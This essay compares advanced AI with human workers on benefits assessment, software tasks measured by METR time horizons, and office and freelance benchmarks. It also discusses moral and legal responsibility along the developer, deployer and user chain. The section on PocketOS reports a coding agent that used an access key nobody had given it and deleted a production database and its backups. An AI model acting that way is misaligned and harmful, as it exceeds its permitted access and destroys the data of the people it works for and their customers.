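# What advanced AI can do compared with people, and who answers for what it does

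## The question, and the kinds of responsibility it raises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, assess claims, drive cars and help select military targets, work that until recently only people did. This raises two linked questions: whether it makes a practical difference that an AI system does a consequential task instead of a person, and who is responsible for the result when the system may have no feelings or intentions.

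In an invented case, a woman is entitled to a housing benefit of £400 a month. The clerk who assesses her claim mistakes her fortnightly wage for a weekly one, so her income looks twice as high as it is, and the office pays her £100. In the next town, an AI system makes the same mistake when it assesses a man with the same wage and rent. He also gets £100, so both are paid £300 a month too little.

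Benefits offices make such mistakes on a large scale. In 2025-26 the British Department for Work and Pensions underpaid claimants by an estimated £1.2 billion, and overpaid them by £1.1 billion, through "official error", according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026). The term covers mistaken assessments by the department, a local authority or the tax office, and does not distinguish a person's mistakes from a program's. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs say an automated tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting for a relief grant unconstitutional, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The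 government has appealed.

### What counts as a practical difference

The American philosopher William James (1907) gives a test for questions like this in *What Pragmatism Means*. He describes campers arguing about whether a man who circles a tree also goes round a squirrel on its trunk, if the squirrel keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man does if "round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the campers settle what they mean, they have no fact left to argue about. James's general rule, which he took from Charles Peirce, is to ask what would be different in practice if one view were true and the other false, and to treat the two views as meaning the same thing if nothing would be.

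A practical difference between a person and an AI system is a difference in the results, reliability, cost or supervision of a task, regardless of what goes on inside the person or system doing it. In the invented case, there is no difference in the results.

That definition is narrower than James's own. In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), he imagined an "automatic sweetheart", a soulless body that laughs, talks and nurses the sick exactly as a living woman would. He thought nobody would accept it as a full equivalent, because people value kind treatment mainly as a sign of the feeling behind it. So a missing inner life can matter in practice when an inner life is part of what people want. It matters a good deal in a friendship, somewhat in an apology, and much less in a rent payment.

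In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Turing (1950) similarly replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. Professor Jefferson had insisted that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone has to solve the mystery before testing performance.

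There is little reason to want an AI that assesses benefits claims to pass for human in conversation. We can still follow Turing in replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test, but use the test to compare the AI's work with a person's.

### Four comparisons

The claim that AI matches people at a task can mean that it can do the task at all, does it as reliably, costs no more, or needs no more supervision. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

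Ability is the easiest to show, since one good result is enough. Showing reliability takes repeated trials. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistance and simulated customer service, running each task five times. From the early 2024 models to those of mid-2026, accuracy rose quickly but reliability improved only a little, though newer models may do better.

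One of their measures, consistency, can differ widely between AI agents with the same average success rate. (AI agents are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser.) Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times, and each succeed in 15 of the 25 attempts. Agent A solves three of the tasks every time and the other two never. Agent B solves every task three times out of five. For a task with success rate *p*, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A scores 1, and B scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. If the tasks are different kinds of claim that an office handles, the office can use A by sending the two kinds it always fails to a person, but it has to check everything B does.

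Time spent checking an AI's work reduces the labour it saves. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to assess a claim and 15 to verify the AI's assessment, the AI saves only five minutes of labour, however cheap its computing is. Supervision also affects how reliable the AI needs to be. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably may still help a clerk who reads every decision before it goes out. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the same agent may be unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

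The clerk and the AI can have the same error rate and still do different amounts of harm. Suppose each handles 1,000 claimants a month and gets 20 wrong, an accuracy of 98 per cent. The clerk's errors fall at random and cost claimants £30 each. The AI misreads one unusual form of payslip, so the same 20 claimants lose £300 each every month. After six months, the clerk's errors have cost more than a hundred people £3,600 in total, while the AI's have cost 20 people £36,000. Each of those 20 has lost £1,800 and quite possibly a tenancy as a result. However, a single faulty rule is easier to find than a clerk's scattered errors, and one correction fixes all 20 cases.

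*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

Several institutions can also make errors about the same people. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, calls it outcome homogenization when every decision-maker rejects the same person, and found that sharing training data between systems makes it worse. Buying models from different suppliers may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent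 by chance, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably a poor fit for the job, and the models are now old, so the study is better evidence that shared errors exist than of how common they are today.

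### Why someone has to answer

Nothing so far depends on what the worker feels or wants, but the next three terms do. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Intention is the aim with which someone acts. A clerk who cuts a payment out of spite intends the loss, but one who cuts it after misreading a payslip does not. Agency is the capacity to act. In a thin sense, that means choosing steps towards a goal and adjusting them as things change. In a fuller sense, it means acting for reasons that one can understand and weigh.

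Something can have some of these properties without the others. A dog can suffer, but nobody asks it to justify its actions. A company pursues plans and signs contracts without having feelings. AI agents are designed to have agency in the thin sense, but people disagree about how much of the rest they have.

The case for holding someone to account does not have to wait for that dispute to end. It runs as follows:

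1. The benefits office owes each claimant a correct decision.
2. The loss depends on what the office pays. It is £300 whether a clerk or an AI system worked out the sum.
3. A claimant whom the office has wrongly underpaid is due an explanation and the missing money, and other claimants have an interest in seeing the fault put right.
4. None of this depends on whether the one who made the mistake feels anything. So the need for someone to answer arises in both towns.

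The opening premise depends on more than the loss itself. A hailstorm can also cost someone £300, and nobody has to answer for that. Someone has to answer here because people set up the office, took on a duty to claimants and handed the assessing to a clerk or a program.

One might object that people care about more than the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 point that people resent an injury done out of contempt in a way that they would not resent the same injury done by accident. That seems right, and it limits the argument. The spiteful clerk has insulted the claimant as well as underpaying her. A system without attitudes could not insult her in that sense, but she would be £300 short either way.

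The argument leaves open who should answer. Its conclusion is compatible with holding responsible the office, the company that built the software, the caseworker who pressed "approve", or even the AI system itself, alone or together.

### Kinds of responsibility and liability

The question is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Causal responsibility means only having brought something about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may deserve no blame.

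A person is morally responsible for something when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths either way, but she is morally responsible for them if she dropped the tube on purpose and not if she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye.

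The two conditions for moral responsibility that matter most here are control and knowledge. On an influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person controls an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons. Hypnosis removes control because the hypnotised person would do the same thing whatever the reasons against it. Philosophers disagree about whether control has to last until the moment of harm. The handbook chapter argues that it does not. In its example, a driver who knows she has epilepsy and drives anyway can be responsible for hitting a cyclist during a seizure, because she chose to run the risk.

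The knowledge condition concerns what the person was aware of, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses it at length. Ignorance is an excuse only for someone who had no duty to know. A motorist who causes a crash by running a red light is still to blame even if they had never heard that red means stop, because drivers have a duty to know the rule. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone meets both conditions when an autonomous system errs.

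Answerability is the duty to explain an action and respond to the people it affected. A hospital director who meets a family after a surgeon's mistake is answerable for it despite not having performed the operation.

Legal liability is different again, because a court can order someone to pay who deserves no moral blame. Four forms of it matter for AI:

- Fault liability requires carelessness or a wrongful state of mind. A driver who was reading messages pays for the car she hits.
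- Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's acts. A bakery pays when its driver knocks down a wall on the delivery round.
- Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product. A manufacturer pays when a kettle's bad wiring starts a fire.
- Strict liability covers harm caused despite reasonable care. In many legal systems the keeper of a tiger pays for a mauling, however good the cage.

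These kinds of responsibility overlap. Product liability, for example, is often strict. Vicarious liability spares the victim from proving that the employer was careless, but it normally requires a wrong by the employee. That requirement is hard to apply when a program does the employee's work, because the law does not treat the program as a person. A defendant does not have to be sentient to be sued, since courts regularly order companies to pay damages.

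### Developer, deployer and user

An AI system usually reaches the people it affects through a chain of companies and people. The developer is the company that builds the model, the deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, and the user is the person who gives it a task. In the invented case, they are a software company, the benefits office and a caseworker who uploads the payslip. Real chains can be messier, since another firm may adapt the model before the office buys it, and a freelancer who runs a model at home is both deployer and user. The claimant is outside the chain and probably had no say in how the system was built or used.

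Knowledge and control are unevenly divided along this chain. The developer has the test results and can change the model, but may never see a claimant's file. The office decides which claims go to the system and whether anyone reviews them. The caseworker has the claimant's payslip, perhaps among two hundred others. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible, because users knowingly take a risk. Its examples, however, are a commander who decides to deploy an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. The commander is closer to a deployer than to a user. A caseworker whose employer requires the software has chosen very little, so the reasoning fits the office better than the caseworker.

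Often several parties will each have contributed to a harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The chapter's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. Many people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them bore. Responsibility for the benefits claim could be similarly divided among a developer that never tested fortnightly payslips, an office that cut its reviewers and a caseworker who approved the result without checking it. A claimant with rent due needs to know whom to ask for the £300 before anyone has worked out each party's share of the blame.

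## Software tasks: how long a job AI can finish

Software is one of the easiest kinds of work on which to compare AI with people, because much of it can be checked quickly and clearly by running tests that a program either passes or fails. The best-known measure of progress on such work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR describes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

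### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure because benchmark scores gave little idea of what a model could do in practice. A manager who hears that a model scored 70 per cent on a test still does not know which jobs to give it. She learns more from hearing that it finishes about half of the jobs that take an engineer an hour. METR arrives at such a figure in five steps:

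1. It assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.
2. It times people with relevant expertise on the tasks. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task.
3. It runs an AI model on the same tasks and records how often the model succeeds.
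4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and often the length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction comes to one half. Put another way, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*k*.

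A hypothetical model has a horizon of eight hours and a *k* of 1. On a task that takes a person one hour, its odds of success are 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. On a 32-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on two-hour tasks, so its horizon falls from eight hours to two when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

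The eight hours measure how difficult the task is. The model might finish it in ten minutes, or run all night and fail. The figure also doesn't mean that the model could do an engineer's job for a day, since few working days consist of one self-contained task with clear criteria for success.

The success rate that matters depends on how long it takes to check the work. If a test suite can reject bad code in a minute, a company can rerun the model until the code passes, and a 50 per cent success rate may be enough.

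### The trend up to November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 20 November 2026) reported that models' horizons, the length of job they can finish, were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

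If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times a year, which is about a tenfold increase. A one-hour horizon would become a ten-hour horizon in a year.

The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Twenty months later it was 27 hours. It had doubled every 4.2 months on average, growing about sevenfold a year. If it had grown tenfold a year from the same start, it would have reached about 46 hours.

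The two rates need not match. METR fits its trend to many models, whereas the comparison with March 2025 uses only two points, so an error in either changes the result. The two figures also come from different tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, probably because the new tasks differed slightly in difficulty (METR, 2026). This raised the estimated growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year, although the models had not changed. Growth has also been uneven. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the rate from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year.

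| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (Cotra) | a little over 6 months | just under 4 times |
| Since 2024, original tasks (METR) | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, tasks revised in January 2026 (METR) | 89 days | 17 times |
| Trend reported in November 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues) | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| March 2025 to November 2026, end points only | 4.2 months | 7 times |

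*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether progress had sped up on METR's horizons and three other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked which best predicted the later part. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a line two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These three measures focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress was steady on the fourth measure, which gave models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed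 a modest speed-up.

### How far to trust the numbers

Long horizons are the hardest to measure. In March, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was passing most of the tests, so few tasks were hard enough to show its limit. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, and even the revised set was nearly used up by February. METR warned on its methods page that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

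The new tasks solve that problem, but timing several experts on a job that lasts days is slow and expensive. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in its figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend survives because an error that lengthens every task's time by the same proportion changes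 all the horizons together and leaves their growth rate the same.

An error that affected only long tasks would distort the measured growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the chart would understate how fast horizons grew. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

A tenfold increase in time horizon may also be harder for AI to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated the shape of the relationship between task difficulty and human time from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in earlier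 years may therefore have been easier than it looked. The rise since March 2025 began above 30 minutes, so this does not explain it.

These checks give more support to the growth rate than to any single horizon. Cotra's forecasts are a useful test because she wrote them down in advance. In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure was 27 hours, on harder tasks.

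### Tasks that need judgement

METR also tried tasks that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's researchers judged that none of the tests would be useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

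Models are getting better at designing tests. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". But there are few such tasks, people have to grade them, and graders can disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

This matters when comparing AI with people because a software job usually involves both kinds of work. An engineer asked to speed up a payment system first has to find out what is slow, decide whether it is worth fixing and guess what the change might break. She then has something that resembles a METR task.

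### What happens inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their own staff use models, which show how AI performs on real work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

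A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November and was less encouraging. When researchers delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 per cent of them without help, up from 23 per cent in March. The two reports are compatible, because an agent that can finish a three-day task under direction may still fail about half of its three-hour tasks when nobody steps in.

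Results also varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of training-run checks, which involve watching for faults while a new model learns. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers spent as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. That can be worth paying if the agents do a month's work in a day, but an AI does not necessarily cost less than an employee.

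According to Google DeepMind figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Steering could mean one short correction or an afternoon of them, so the labour AI saves could vary widely. Still, the 88 per cent figure would presumably be much lower if AI needed no more supervision than a trusted colleague.

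METR has tried to measure directly how much time AI saves, by comparing how long developers take with and without it. According to its progress report, early 2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. In a follow-up with newer models, AI seemed to speed them up, but the experiment had become hard to run. Some developers refused to take part, or held back some jobs, because they expected to lose time by working without AI. The jobs on which AI helped most were therefore missing, and the true gain was probably larger than measured. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time one task takes is no longer a good guide to how much they get done.

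In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a study from outside the AI companies, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from Epoch AI's office.

### Do the benchmarks overstate real work?

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart greatly overstates how long a job AI can finish. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the chart's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, his numbers imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models, extrapolated from METR's data using a general index of AI ability, are 33 and 41 times as long. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 110 times as long in both cases. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal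 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

He attributes this to how benchmark tasks are selected. A machine has to be able to mark them, and such tasks tend to be cleaner than ordinary work, in which instructions are vague and many of the relevant facts are unwritten. OpenAI's results fit this explanation. An agent that succeeds at 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50 per cent horizon between two and three hours. If its 80 per cent horizon is only 12 minutes, its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and it fails a fair number of quite short ones. Something besides length must be causing those failures, plausibly missing context.

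There are good replies, some of which Naam lists himself. One is that the general index may be a poor guide to horizons. His comparison for September uses an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. In November, the longest horizon METR measured for a public model was 27 hours at 50 per cent success, so the horizon at 80 per cent must have been shorter. Part of the gap therefore comes from the extrapolation, and METR's measurements are closer to the companies' experience than the headline ratios suggest. At 50 per cent success, METR's longest horizon is about ten times the one that OpenAI's figures imply.

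Another reply is that staff sometimes ask for things that cannot be done, such as a fix for a fault in someone else's system. If 15 per cent of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, and its 80 per cent horizon shrinks to the length of the easiest tasks. Benchmarks have far fewer impossible tasks because their makers try to remove them. It is also possible that Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use, is well ahead of the other two companies.

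The growth rate is harder to determine. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and November. On METR's curve, with *k* at 1, that corresponds to a horizon nearly three times as long, or a doubling time of about five months. A flatter curve, like the one implied by the 12-minute figure, would give a doubling time of about three months. That is close to METR's figure of 3.6 months and does not fit well with Naam's claim of slow growth, which depends on the 80 per cent point and on only a few months of data. The calculation assumes that researchers delegated the same sort of task in November as in March. If they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, as they may well have, it understates the progress.

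Naam's case is therefore strong on the current horizon but weaker on how fast it is growing. A company that plans around a 27-hour horizon will probably be disappointed by its agents this year. But if the horizon on the company's own work is a tenth as long and grows tenfold a year, that horizon is about a year behind the chart.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, predicts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, that an AI company forced to choose would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

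METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the largest single influence on the forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that speed-up in November was under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

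They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated give late 2027. Their full model, in which faster research produces better AI researchers that speed up research further, gives a median of February 2027 if it has to match the 1.7.

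The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them depend on the same company's recent progress or on what its staff report. METR was also unsure about its estimate, and would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to three times the historical one. At the bottom of that range, AI accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR added that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

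A more basic doubt is whether AI can choose good research questions, which it would have to do to replace every researcher. METR's judgement tasks suggest that this is still a weakness. Lifland and colleagues could answer that AI can speed up research without being good at everything, and that a rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is fast. Their forecast also depends less on METR's chart than Naam implies, since it starts from the observed pace of a company's research. But they changed their forecast this much because of one heavily redacted report, and the next report could lead them to change it back.

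### A proof that nobody has to take on trust

The Riemann hypothesis shows how far AI can go when its work can be checked completely. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that what is now called the zeta function equals zero only at a set of well-understood points and at points on a single line. If so, prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Mathematicians failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude.

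The proof was 17 million lines long, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. Nobody had to read it all, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed the proof, along with a version of 76,000 lines posted on 25 November.

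A reader still has to trust the checking program, Lean, which many people have examined, and confirm that the short statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Beyond that, the author's ability, honesty and understanding of mathematics make no difference. If Claude had made a mistake, Lean would have rejected the proof, and the harm would have been some wasted computing.

Ordinary software rarely offers that protection. Tests can confirm that a program gives the right answers to the cases someone thought of, but not that it does what the customer wanted. Some commands also take effect before anyone has run a test.

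### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of a start-up called PocketOS, the live data its service ran on. The agent worked through Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus model. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it came across an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the database, and deleted both the data and the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and adds that the agent then apologized.

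PocketOS and its customers suffered the immediate loss. The Spanish technology writer Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, describes what seems to be this case as a temporary loss of data belonging to a company and its clients. By that account, the data came back, and the remaining harm was the interruption and the work needed to repair it.

At least three businesses contributed to the loss. Anthropic developed a model that would use a key nobody had given it for the task. Cursor's maker built the tool that let the model run commands. PocketOS left a powerful key where the agent could find it, and kept backups that the agent could also delete. PocketOS's cloud storage provider might also have contributed, if its system carried out such a drastic command without asking for confirmation.

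If a human contractor had done the same thing, PocketOS could have claimed against the contractor for carelessness, or against the firm that sent him. With an AI agent, it would have to show that one of the companies was careless or had broken a contract. Contracts for business software often exclude liability for lost data or cap it at the customer's fees. If a firm pays £40 a month for a coding tool and loses £50,000 of trade when the tool deletes its records, a cap of one year's fees would limit its claim to £480. Product liability law often gives little help either, because it mainly covers injury and property damage rather than lost trade.

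Terms like these leave most of the risk with the deployer, which in this case was also the user. That is partly reasonable, since PocketOS controlled the key and the backups and could easily have protected both. But it had no control over what the model did when it found the key, and no practical way to test for it. Its customers had no control over any of this, and because their contracts were with PocketOS, they would normally have to take their complaints to it, regardless of what it could recover from its suppliers.

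They could not have seen this risk in a model's time horizon, because METR counts an agent that gives up on a task and an agent that deletes the database as one failure each. The risk may even grow with the horizon, since longer jobs usually require access to more systems.

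## Paid office and freelance work

Automated tests can't check most paid work, because a price quote or an advertisement is good if the client can use it. Researchers who compare AI with people on such work therefore usually have someone judge the results. In 2026, the best AI models won more than twice as often as they lost against experienced professionals on one such test, but failed five out of six projects on another.

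### GDPval: office tasks

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well AI does the work that US professionals do on computers. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector they picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay, which gave them 44. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then drew on their own work to write 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. One task is to prepare a quote for a prospective client of a medical equipment maker, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards from the World Health Organization. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

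For 220 of the tasks, the researchers gave AI models the same request and files that the professional had. Other experts in the occupation then compared the unlabeled results. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which they judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The experts could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, since OpenAI's models often used dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

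Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6 per cent. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The model won 60 per cent of comparisons, tied 14 per cent and lost 26 per cent. That is better than parity, where graders judge AI results to be as good as those of a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks.

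AI companies still quote GDPval or versions of it when they release models, according to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). In one popular version, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, an AI judge compares models only with each other, so the scores show which model is ahead but cannot update the 74 per cent.

Two experts who graded the same pair of deliverables agreed 71 per cent of the time, so many individual verdicts depended on the grader. The averages are steadier because each model produced three answers to each task and three people graded each answer. Presentation also affected the grades. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly and look at its files as images before submitting them, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

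The win-or-tie rate gives a rough idea of how much labour AI could save. Suppose a professional lets the AI try a task once, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if it is not good enough. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the task takes her *T* hours and the check takes *r* hours, she saves on average

*pT* − *r*

hours. On a seven-hour task with a one-hour check, that is 2.3 hours at the best 2025 rate and 4.2 hours at the February 2026 rate. The calculation assumes that she notices every bad result.

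### The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, gathered 240 projects for the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They bought most of these as samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. One is a 3D model of earbuds with five animations of their features, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments, which took 30 hours. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client $633, though half cost $200 or less.

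An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Typical failures were amateurish drawings, videos that stopped early and houses that changed shape from one view to the next. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent.

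Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent, a figure from before grading was finished. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, and 16.1 per cent fits 35 successes out of 218. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* later listed 15.8 per cent, which fits 38 out of 240, so the later figure is the better one to use. The difference hardly matters, because the margin of error would run from about 12 to 21 per cent if the projects were a random sample of freelance work.

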